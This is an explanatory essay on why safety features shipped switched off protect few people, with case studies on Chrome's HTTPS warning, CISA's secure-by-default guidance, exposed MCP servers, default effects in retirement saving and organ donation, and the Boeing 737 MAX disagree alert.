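# Safety features that exist in code but are not on by default

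## What separates a safety feature that exists from one that protects

A safeguard is any mechanism meant to prevent or limit harm, such as an alert, a filter, a login check or a monitor. Many products contain working safeguards that protect nobody because the maker shipped them switched off, sells them as an extra, leaves the customer to set them up, or left them out of the route that the harmful activity takes. This happens in aircraft, cars, login systems, programming libraries and AI products. Whether a safeguard protects anyone depends largely on the default, which is what a system does when nobody changes a setting.

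Web pages travel over HTTP, which sends everything unencrypted, or HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody on the network in between can read or alter it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 setting in Google's Chrome browser called "Always Use Secure Connections", which makes Chrome try HTTPS first and warn the user before opening a public site without it. The setting was off until a user turned it on. Google turned it on by default during 2026, first for users of Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode and then for everyone, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October. For most of the four years in between, the warning worked but did not protect users who had never turned it on.

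### Six questions inside the word "has"

Chrome "had" the warning in 2023, but that leaves open nearly everything a user would want to know. "Had" combines six questions, and a safeguard can fail at any of them.

| Step | Question | A failure at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Built | Does working code exist? | A company's safety policy promises a monitor that no engineer has written. |
| Shipped | Does the released product contain it? | Engineers finish a filter and leave it out of the version that customers install. |
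| Enabled | Is it on? | Chrome's warning sits in a settings menu with the switch off. |
| Applied | Does it cover this path, the route by which the activity reaches the system? | A filter screens what people type into an app and ignores the same text when it arrives from another company's software. |
| Enforced | Does it stay on when the user or operator wants it off? | An employee turns off a virus scanner because it slows a download. |
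| Effective | Does it stop the harm when it runs? | A spam filter checks every message and misses most of the spam. |

A safeguard that passes the first two steps is a shipped capability. It becomes active protection only if it is on, covers the activity in question and takes effect when someone needs it. It doesn't also have to be enforced, meaning that the user can't turn it off, because an optional safeguard still protects a user who leaves it on. Enforcement matters most where the user is the source of the danger. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime will turn off any filter they can, whereas few drivers want to disconnect their airbags.

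*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) uses part of this sequence to grade the security mechanisms of coding-agent harnesses, the software that gives a language model the tools and permissions to write and run code. The grader works through four questions in order and stops once one settles the grade: whether there is enough evidence to tell, whether the mechanism exists in the product, whether it is active by default, and whether an ordinary user can disable it with one documented option. "Default" means the standard startup after a clean installation, with no opt-in and no changed settings. If the evidence conflicts, the grade is "unknown". A mechanism can get the best grade and still miss a path or fail against a real attack, because the four questions don't cover either possibility.

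A safeguard can also be on but in a mode designed to block nothing. Content Security Policy is a web standard that lets a site's owners list the scripts a visitor's browser may run. They can set it to block all other scripts or only to report them. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), a study of a related browser protection, cites research that followed 10,000 highly ranked websites from 2012 to 2018 and found that 56% stayed in report-only mode throughout. This mode is useful for showing owners what a policy would break, but it does not stop an attacker's script from running.

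### The ways of being off

"Off" covers several situations, which differ in who would have to act to change them.

Some safeguards ship disabled, behind an internal flag that only the maker's engineers can change. Customers can't fix that and may not know about it. They can turn on an opt-in safeguard themselves, but only if they know the setting exists and understand what it is for. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a 2023 guide for software makers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partners, notes that many security controls are "toggled off by default" or take customers time to configure.

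Customers must pay extra for other safeguards. Single sign-on, which lets an organisation manage its staff's logins in one place, costs extra in some business software, and critics call the surcharge the "SSO tax". CISA reports that some services also charge for multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password, and it urges makers to stop charging for security logs. These charges hit small organisations hardest because they have the least money for extras. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one alert worked only if the buyer had paid for a separate option.

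Other safeguards are available only as parts that someone has to assemble and configure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. *Exposed by Design* (2026) assessed MCP servers open to the internet and found that 91.8% required no authentication, so anyone who found the address could connect. The study attributes this to how the protocol developed rather than to careless developers. The protocol's designers originally expected a server to run on the user's own machine, where the operating system keeps other programs out. They specified connections over the web later, but the standard one-line command for creating a server still produced one without authentication. The study compares this with the early history of Elasticsearch and Redis, two databases that also shipped open to the network and needed a large clean-up afterwards.

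A safeguard can also be missing from one path. The operating system protected the MCP servers' local route, but nothing protected their web route. CISA describes a plainer case, in which a manufacturer fixed a flaw in how its product screened user input, and researchers or attackers then found other parts of the code that the fix had never reached. Sometimes the gap is deliberate. Google left private sites, such as a home router's settings page, out of the default version of Chrome's warning because only an attacker on the same local network could exploit them.

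Finally, people suspend safeguards during testing so they don't interfere with what is being tested. Uber did this with emergency braking in its self-driving test car, and AI laboratories have done it with their models. A test version running on a real road or network may therefore lack protections that the customer version has.

### Coverage times efficacy

How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on its coverage and its efficacy. Coverage is the share of relevant activity the safeguard applies to, and efficacy is how often it stops the harm when it applies. On a single path, the share of harm prevented is coverage multiplied by efficacy.

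A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests when it is on, but is on for only 4% of activity, would stop 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8% of the harm. A cruder filter that catches 70% and is on for 90% of activity would stop 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%, more than sixteen times as much. Improving the first filter's accuracy can't close that gap, because even a perfect filter would stop only 4% of the harm at 4% coverage. To match the cruder filter, the 95% filter would have to be on for about two thirds of activity.

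Most systems have more than one path, and the sum then runs over all of them, with each path weighted by its share of the harmful activity:

harm prevented = sum over paths of (share of harmful activity × coverage × efficacy)

A hypothetical AI service has three paths. One is the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model.

| Path | Share of harmful activity | Coverage | Efficacy | Harm prevented |
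|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 60% | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| API | 30% | 50% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Internal use | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 67.5% |

The company can truthfully advertise a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests, even though about a third of the harm gets through. Improving the filter to catch 99% would raise the overall share of harm stopped to about 74%. Applying the 90% filter to the whole API would raise it to 81%, and would probably be less work.

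The formula works only if coverage is measured as a share of harmful activity, so the 4% in the first example has to be 4% of that activity. A maker usually knows the share of users who have turned the filter on, and the two figures match only if those users face average risk. Users who opt in may face more risk, as journalists and system administrators do when attackers single them out. If the 4% who opt in attract 20% of the attacks, the filter stops 19% of the harm. If they are instead cautious people who attract 1% of the attacks, it stops less than 1%. When a safeguard restrains its own user, the people who mean harm are the least likely to opt in, so coverage of harmful activity can be close to zero no matter how many other people turn the filter on.

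The formula also treats each path's share of the harm as fixed, but attackers can switch paths. Someone blocked by a filter in the app can try the API. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about the web, where a single insecure page load can be enough to give an attacker a foothold. A browser that makes 98% of its connections securely has therefore not removed 98% of the danger. The sum is best read as an estimate for the current mix of activity, and it is a poor forecast of what determined attackers will do next.

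### Why makers ship safeguards off

Makers have reasons for leaving a safeguard off, and some of the reasons are good.

A stricter default can break things that customers rely on. The owner of a public website can get an HTTPS certificate easily and for free. Getting one for a private address such as 192.168.0.1 is much harder, because different devices on different networks use the same address and no single owner can vouch for it. A warning on every such page would have bothered people about a problem they could not easily fix. CISA also acknowledges that some customers delay upgrades because they fear that existing functions will stop working.

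False alarms also make a warning less effective, because people who see it often learn to click through it, even in the cases that matter. In 2015 only around 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, so a warning on the rest would have affected more than half of all page loads. Before adopting the new default, Google tried it on a small percentage of users. Thompson and colleagues report that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and that 95% of users saw fewer than three.

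Cost and speed also matter. Checks take computing time to run and engineers' time to write. CISA accepts that building security in may raise development costs and that smaller makers may struggle with much of its advice. Some makers say they charge for security features because few customers ask for them and they cost more to maintain. CISA replies that few customers will call to complain or bargain, that not all of them understand what the features do, and that every feature costs something to maintain. Makers rarely charge extra for keeping a customer's data intact. Zabierek and Lord (2026) write in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety.

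Customers also differ in how often they open private, unencrypted pages. A web developer does so all day, and another user may almost never do so. Any single default will suit one of them badly. That is a fair argument for having a switch, but it doesn't settle whether the switch should be on or off by default.

On the whole, these are better reasons to delay turning on a safeguard than to leave it off for good. Use of HTTPS had levelled off at 95 to 99% by about 2020, and the new default came six years later. Google used part of that time well, building the version for public sites and a way for secure pages to reach devices on a home network. But when it contacted the companies behind most of the remaining insecure traffic, it found that for many of them the change was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

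### Secure by default, and the loosening guide

In a guide published in April 2023 and expanded that October, CISA and its partners put the responsibility on the maker. The October edition also applies to makers of AI systems. They call a product secure by default if it is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". Such a product has its most important controls on from the start and warns customers that departing from the safe settings raises their risk. CISA and its partners also ask that multi-factor authentication for administrators' accounts be on until someone turns it off.

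CISA's guidance mainly criticizes hardening guides, in which makers explain how to make their products safe after purchase. According to CISA, some guides are hard to find, and others require expert knowledge or even require customers to write extra software. Some are written by engineers who don't know how attackers work, and these fail even when customers follow them exactly. Attackers can also use the guides to find weak points in installations whose owners haven't followed them. And millions of customers each have to repeat work that the maker could have done once.

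The proposed replacement for the hardening guide is a loosening guide. The product arrives with its protections on, and the guide explains which ones a customer might relax and what each change would risk, in terms a senior executive can use to decide. A customer who never opens the guide then stays protected, rather than exposed as with a hardening guide. Many people never open such guides. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), a study of questions about securing systems on the Stack Exchange forums, found that users often assumed default settings were secure enough, though some of those defaults, including the encryption options of common web servers, fell short of recommended practice. Experiments on retirement saving and other choices show that people in general have a strong tendency to keep whatever default they get.

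CISA also asks makers to find out what happens after the sale. Its questions for field tests include whether customers follow the hardening guide correctly and whether the product's security features resist real attacks, which are in effect questions about coverage and efficacy. If a maker points out that the victim of a break-in had not enabled a feature, CISA wants the maker to also say whether the feature would have prevented the break-in, and to consider making it the default at no charge. When it launched a series of public alerts on the subject, CISA similarly argued that if customers keep making the same mistake with a setting, the maker should change the default rather than just repeat the advice.

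The guidance is voluntary, and official support for it has weakened since 2023. CISA has archived its announcement of the October edition, with a notice that such material may not reflect current policy. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the Secure by Design initiative, which includes the guide, resigned in April 2025. By then some 300 firms had signed the accompanying pledge, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The agency has not dropped the idea. Its acting director at the time told CyberScoop that encouraging companies to build more secure products would remain a priority, and in July 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that a CISA official had presented new advice on disclosing software flaws as support for the initiative. In an August 2026 review of software vulnerabilities, CISA again asked makers to take over the burden from their customers.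 Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, comments that too many vendors have moved too slowly despite years of such requests.

Some of the work has moved outside government. The industry group SAFECode and the Center for Internet Security wrote a guide for developers that is the basis for a new standard from the European body ETSI. The Center for Internet Security's *Secure by Design v1.1 A Guide to Assessing Software Security Practices* (2026) updated the guide in July. In November 2026 Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, to measure the state of software security and push for market and policy incentives that would hold software makers responsible for it.

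## Why people keep the default: evidence from retirement plans and other choices

The argument for secure defaults assumes that most people will keep whatever setting they receive. Some of the best evidence comes from American retirement plans, where employers' records show what people did with their own money. In a 401(k), a savings plan offered through an employer, workers put a percentage of each paycheck into an investment account, and many employers add a matching contribution. Under traditional opt-in plans, new employees save nothing until they sign up. With automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a preset percentage, and they can change the percentage or leave the plan.

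### Automatic enrolment

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that switched its retirement plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment for new employees. They compared people who joined before the change with people who joined after it. The main difference between the groups was what happened to those who did nothing. Among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 37% of the earlier group were saving in the plan, compared with 86% of the later group.

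The default also influenced how much people saved and how they invested it. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees kept both the default savings rate and the default investment, a combination few of the earlier employees had chosen. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes another company that raised its default from 3% of pay to 6%. After about a year and a half, 28% of employees under the 3% default were saving 3%, and 24% were saving 6%. Under the 6% default, 4% were saving 3%, and 49% were saving 6%. A low default can therefore keep people from saving as much as they would otherwise have chosen.

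Preference alone does not explain why these employees kept the default. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68% of employees said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did so. The default also influenced participation more than money did. When one employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching contributions, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

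The gap narrows with time, because people under opt-in gradually sign up. At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months of service but by 31 to 34 points after three years.

### What happens when people have to choose

A company that requires an answer from everyone can find out how many people would join its retirement plan if they couldn't put off the decision. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tried this with organ donation, asking 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to become one. When the default was to be a donor, 82% remained one. When people had to choose, with no default, 79% said yes.

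Nearly as many people agreed when they had to choose as when the default was opt-out, which suggests that the opt-out default had not included many unwilling people. The opt-in default had left out people who would have said yes if asked directly. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort can explain little of the difference.

The choices in that experiment were hypothetical, however. In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) connected their experiment to the Massachusetts donor registry, so the answers of 1,043 residents took effect at once. Some participants could tick a box to register, and others had to answer yes or no. Among the 377 who were not yet donors, the yes/no question produced slightly fewer registrations, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have missed an effect smaller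 than about 14 percentage points in this group, but not one as large as the 37 points in the hypothetical version. Kessler and Roth also found no overall effect in California, New York and Hawaii, which had changed the question on their driver's licence forms. They did not test an opt-out default, which US law does not allow for organ donation.

Beshears and colleagues report that requiring a choice did make a difference in a real retirement plan, raising participation after three months by 28 percentage points compared with opt-in. Opt-in took two and a half years to reach the same level. The results probably differ partly because Kessler and Roth put the question in front of everyone, including the people with the tick box, while an employee in an opt-in plan could go for months without facing it. Being asked again also mattered, as 27% of the unregistered participants signed up even though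 all of them had passed up an earlier chance. An unticked box on a screen that everyone sees is a much smaller obstacle than a switch that users have to find in a menu.

### How large the effect is, and what causes it

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, the two groups' means differed by 0.68 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points. An increase of that size would take a 40% share under opt-in to 67% under opt-out.

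Most defaults will have a larger or smaller effect than that. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a statistically significant increase, ten found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose the option. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. The researchers speculate that this is because people hold firmer views about the environment.

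The researchers also tested three explanations for why people keep a default. Two trained raters read each study and scored how strongly each explanation was likely to apply, and the researchers checked whether higher scores went with larger effects.

| Explanation | Why someone keeps the default | Did higher scores go with larger effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | They take it as a recommendation from whoever chose it. | Yes |
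| Endowment | They see it as what they already have, so changing it feels like a loss. | Yes, though less clearly in one statistical check |
| Ease | Keeping it takes less thought and effort. | No |

Effort may still matter despite the result for ease, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Real institutions vary this a great deal. Chile, for instance, once replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement. Beshears and colleagues report that a simpler sign-up form, with one box to tick for a preset savings rate, raised participation by 10 to 20 percentage points among employees who had not been saving. The raters were also guessing at people's motives from descriptions of the studies, and most of the variation remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for the raters' scores.

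The Dutch survey experiment *Default as advice?* tested endorsement more directly. Its 1,076 participants made hypothetical choices about their pension funds' policies. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers removed the suggestion that the preselected option was advice, the effect was still 11 to 22 points. Endorsement therefore seems to explain only part of the default effect. Perceived endorsement is a particular problem for safeguards that are off by default, because a user may reasonably conclude that the maker considers them unnecessary. The Stack Exchange users who assumed that default settings were secure enough reasoned similarly.

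### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averages of published results can be too high. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as setting a default, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that adjusts for this bias and found an average of d = 0.04.

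Their title is stronger than their evidence on defaults. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence for an effect was inconclusive. When they used only the most precise result from each study, this estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence leaned towards an effect.

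Researchers have also questioned whether the average effect means much. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticized both sides for combining very different interventions. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that this variation is an important issue. Their original letter had already said that some nudges might work even where the average effect was zero.

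Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the criticism further. The correction methods assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Because 91% of the published results are positive, the methods imply that the missing negative results went unpublished. Most nudges may instead have small positive effects while a few may have large ones, and the data alone can't show which explanation is right. Using only positive results and correcting for selection, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This supports the view that some nudges work, but it doesn't estimate the average for nudges in general because it leaves out the ones that backfired.

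After adjusting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion about climate nudges in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the default studies they pooled for publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated the average effect. One test even suggested that studies with larger effects were missing. But they warn that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these do, so the average of 0.68 may be too high. This is much less of a concern for the evidence from retirement plans, because it comes from employers' records rather than small experiments, the same pattern appears at several large companies, and a jump from 37% to 86% would still be large if it were somewhat overstated.

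### Changing the setting and changing the outcome

Automatic enrolment clearly gets people into retirement plans, but its purpose is to leave them with more money in retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how far it does this at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

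Across the nine firms, the policies raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6% of income. Older methods would have estimated 2.6%. The average was also 0.6% at the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment. Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate for those four firms shrinks as it accounts for more of what happens to the money.

| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving, as a percentage of pay |
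|---|---|
| First year of employment only | 2.2 |
| First five years of employment | 1.8 |
| Also employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Also money that people withdraw, mostly when they leave | 0.6 |

The first drop occurs because employees who have to opt in catch up. The second occurs because, under plan rules, workers who leave too soon lose some of their employer's contributions. The largest drop comes from withdrawals. Across the firms, people who changed jobs took out 42% of their balances in cash.

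The yearly increases were less popular than enrolment itself. At the five firms that had them, only 40% of employees still there on the first scheduled date accepted the increase. In a larger group of 21 plans, acceptance was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase arrived. Acceptance was also higher, at around 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have noticed the increases more. A default that visibly reduces someone's pay again each year gives them repeated reasons to opt out. Users may turn off a safeguard that repeatedly interrupts their work for the same reason.

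Nine firms are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues caution that a larger, more representative one could give a different figure. Not all the withdrawals are mistakes, since someone between jobs may need the money. Still, other large datasets also show substantial cash-outs and forfeited contributions, so the early jump in participation is a poor guide to how much people end up saving.

Organ donation shows a similar gap. Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries and found that in opt-in countries between 4% and 28% of people were registered or presumed donors, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in opt-out countries. Yet they estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donations by only about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Families can refuse, doctors may hesitate to rely on presumed consent, and a suitable recipient may not be available. Steffel, Williams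 and Tannenbaum reviewed the wider evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020) and concluded that opt-out does increase donations and transplants, but that the default is only one of many influences.

Turning a safeguard on by default can increase its coverage without preventing proportionally more harm if people move the risky activity to a path the safeguard doesn't cover, much as some savers moved money back out of their accounts.

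### What is different about software

Employees offered an opt-in retirement plan usually know it exists, and many eventually join. People who run software may never learn that a particular safeguard exists, so they are less likely to turn it on later.

In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) examined how customers had configured three products. Their main data were the settings of every customer using one version of a commercial storage system, many thousands in all. They checked the results against smaller collections of configuration files for the Apache web server and the MySQL database.

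| Product | Settings studied | Changed by more than half of users | Changed by fewer than 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% |
| Apache | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| MySQL | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% |

The Apache and MySQL files came from online forums and mailing lists, where people often post because something has gone wrong, so those users may not be typical. The study also covered settings of every kind, and many defaults stay in place because they work well, but people also keep defaults that don't suit them. Depending on the product, 17.5% to 53.3% of the configuration errors that Xu and colleagues examined happened because someone had wrongly left a default in place. In one case, the data-processing system Hadoop stored its data in a temporary folder by default, and users lost the data when their machines restarted.

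Most of the people in the study were system administrators, who know more about computers than the average user, but they still had a great deal to learn. In 2015, MySQL had 461 settings and a 3,989-page manual. By 2025 it had more than 600 settings, according to *The Same Only Different* (2025). *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) notes that cloud computing has brought in many administrators with limited expertise, yet administrators still usually configure servers by editing a text file designed for people who understand each option. Xu and colleagues found that people were more likely to change settings with visible effects. This works against safeguards, which often do nothing noticeable until something goes wrong.

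In software, one administrator also often decides for thousands of people, for example whether staff need a second check when they log in. Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 employees each, and 37% of decision-makers turn on an optional safeguard. If employees decide for themselves, about 370 people are protected at a typical company. If administrators decide, 37 companies protect everyone and 63 protect no one. Overall coverage is the same, but an administrator can expose an entire company by oversight or fix the problem for everyone in it.

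Finally, people copy configurations. Xu and colleagues found that users often chose the same few values for a setting, which they attribute partly to shared templates. Users of Puppet and Chef, two tools for setting up many machines automatically, traditionally exchange ready-made configurations, and developers of AI agents copy templates too. Someone who copies a template with a safeguard turned off may never realize there was a choice. If the template explicitly turns the safeguard off, it will usually stay off in the copies even after the maker turns it on by default.

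## Boeing 737 MAX: a warning that worked only with a paid option

The manual for the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet that entered service in 2017, described a cockpit warning that worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate display. Airlines therefore could not rely on the manual to learn whether the warning worked on their aircraft. The fault came to light after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The main cause of both crashes was a flight-control program called MCAS, and it is less clear how much the missing warning mattered.

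### The sensors, the alert and the dial

An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures AOA with two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which turn to line up with the airflow. When a vane fails, the pilots may get a false stall warning or a wrong airspeed reading without knowing that the vane caused it.

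The "AOA DISAGREE" alert is a message that should appear on both pilots' main displays when the two readings differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. Boeing introduced it in 2006 on the previous generation of the aircraft, the 737 NG, and fitted it to every new NG from then on. The AOA indicator is a separate dial that shows the angle itself. Boeing had offered it as an option since 1999. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the MAX, found that fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial.

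Boeing meant the alert to be standard on the MAX too, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the company had told airlines so. An airline that declined the dial had no reason to think it was also giving up the alert.

### How the alert came to depend on the dial

Boeing's supplier Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, wrote the display software. In January 2014, a joint review produced a Boeing requirement that tied the alert to the dial. That June, Collins noticed that the requirement for the alert did not mention this link and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that the alert should not depend on the dial. The versions Collins delivered in January and April 2015 followed that answer.

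A repair to something else then restored the link. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear at the same time as a flag meaning that a sensor was supplying no valid data. Comparing a good reading with an invalid one is meaningless, so the alert should have stayed off. In July Collins made the software check that the dial was on display before it showed the alert. The rule changed as follows:

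- Before: show the alert if the sensors disagree.
- After: show the alert if the dial is on display and the sensors disagree.

The extra condition solved the problem on aircraft with the dial, but on aircraft without one it was never true, so the alert could never appear. Boeing retested the software, found that the flag problem was gone, and accepted the repair on 29 July. The committee concluded that nobody at Boeing seemed to realise what else the repair had changed.

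In May 2019 Boeing issued a statement, reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, that attributed the link between the warning and the paid option to the software "delivered to Boeing". That is accurate but incomplete, because Boeing had asked for the link in early 2014 and had tested and accepted the 2015 version. The committee's history of these exchanges relies heavily on a letter from the attorney for Collins, which had an interest in sharing the blame. But the committee also had the review records and the report showing that Boeing had retested the repair.

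### What Boeing did after it found the fault

The committee's documents and the Indonesian accident report give most of the dates. The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | The FAA certified the 737 MAX. |
| August 2017 | Three months after airlines began flying the MAX, Boeing found the fault in routine tests and reported it to Collins. |
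| September 2017 | Boeing recorded its decision to leave the correction until 2020. |
| October 2017 | Boeing employees discussed how to tell customers. |
| 16 August 2018 | Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air that showed a working alert. |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashed. |
| 6–7 November 2018 | A Boeing bulletin and an FAA directive mentioned that the alert needed the dial. |
| 25 February 2019 | The FAA certified corrected software. |
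| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed. |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounded the MAX. Boeing had delivered one aircraft with the corrected software. |

Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018, and the committee estimates that the alert did not work on about 200 of them, or more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing told KNKT, the Indonesian safety agency, that about 20% of airlines had chosen the dial, according to KNKT's final report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The committee's count of aircraft is the better guide to coverage because airlines differ greatly in size.

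Boeing delayed the correction until the next planned display update, due in 2020 with a later version of the aircraft called the MAX 10, because an internal review had found that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe. One of Boeing's authorized representatives, who do some certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the delay. Someone acting for the regulator therefore knew about the fault in 2017, but Boeing did not brief the FAA itself until after the Lion Air crash. Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* put the delay in telling the FAA at 13 months, but by the committee's dates it was more than 14.

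Boeing could have told its customers without waiting for new software. In October 2017 one employee wrote, "I still think we need a bulletin" to let pilots know what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, a routine notice to airlines, because Boeing did not consider the alert a safety issue. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, was asked about this at a 2019 hearing and said, "I am not sure why we didn't notify the customers of that."

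### The missing alert in the two crashes

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On any one flight, it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single bad reading could trigger it. If the bad reading continued, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots countered it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training.

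On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar fitted a refurbished left sensor to the Lion Air aircraft. It read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilots' controls to warn of a stall, ran for almost the whole flight. MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times before the crew cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer.

In Jakarta, the captain reported the warnings he had seen on the displays and panels: one for disagreeing airspeeds, one for disagreeing altitudes, and a pressure light. He did not report the stick shaker or that he had cut power to the motor. An engineer followed the repair procedure for the altitude warning, flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, and released the aircraft, which crashed on its next flight.

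KNKT concluded that if an AOA DISAGREE message had appeared, the crew would most likely have reported it as well. The repair procedure for that message, unlike those for the airspeed and altitude warnings, included a check of the sensors' values, which would have revealed the error. KNKT listed the missing alert as one of nine contributing factors, in chronological order rather than by importance. The House committee called it the most important of at least three missed chances to catch the bad sensor. The others were the repair shop's tests and the installation test in Denpasar.

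Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the dial either. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings, both sensors read normally during the takeoff roll. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. That gap of about 59 degrees was far above the alert's threshold. But because the fault began during the flight, an alert could not have prompted a repair beforehand, as it might have at Lion Air.

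### What a working alert could have changed

Boeing held that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and other primary instruments, and that the alert provided "supplemental information only". The alert's checklist did not require the crew to do anything. AINonline's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that a Boeing safety board considered the question again in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, and reached the same conclusion. An FAA board agreed in February 2019 that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition.

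Boeing's argument is fairly strong when applied to pilots already in trouble. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, which did not use the comparison between the sensors. It would have added to several other warnings, and KNKT found that the number of warnings already made the problem harder to understand. The alert's checklist listed airspeed and altitude errors to expect but didn't mention that the nose might be forced down. The alert might still have helped the Lion Air crew see that their warnings had a single source. Boeing acknowledged to the committee that the alert "would help in understanding" the effects of an undetected sensor failure. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after Boeing had warned pilots about such failures. They cut power to the stabilizer motor but still lost control, so knowing which sensor had failed would probably not have been enough to save them.

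Boeing's argument is weaker for maintenance. Boeing had reasoned that mechanics would still receive other messages, such as those for a stuck or bent vane, but no message led the Jakarta engineer to the sensor. An AOA DISAGREE message might not have either, because the captain left out some of the most serious symptoms and the engineer did not complete a required leak test. Still, the captain did report the warnings the aircraft displayed, which supports KNKT's view that he would have reported AOA DISAGREE too.

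The alert also came from the 737 NG, which did not have MCAS. A sensor disagreement meant unreliable instruments on that aircraft, but on the MAX it could also mean that MCAS was about to push the nose down. Judging the alert by its old role therefore understated its value, even if pilots could not have used it well without knowing about MCAS.

The committee called the alert the most important missed chance to find the faulty sensor, but also wrote that Boeing's actions "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft". These conclusions are hard to reconcile. KNKT's narrower finding, that the missing alert made the fault harder for the crew and maintenance staff to diagnose, is easier to defend.

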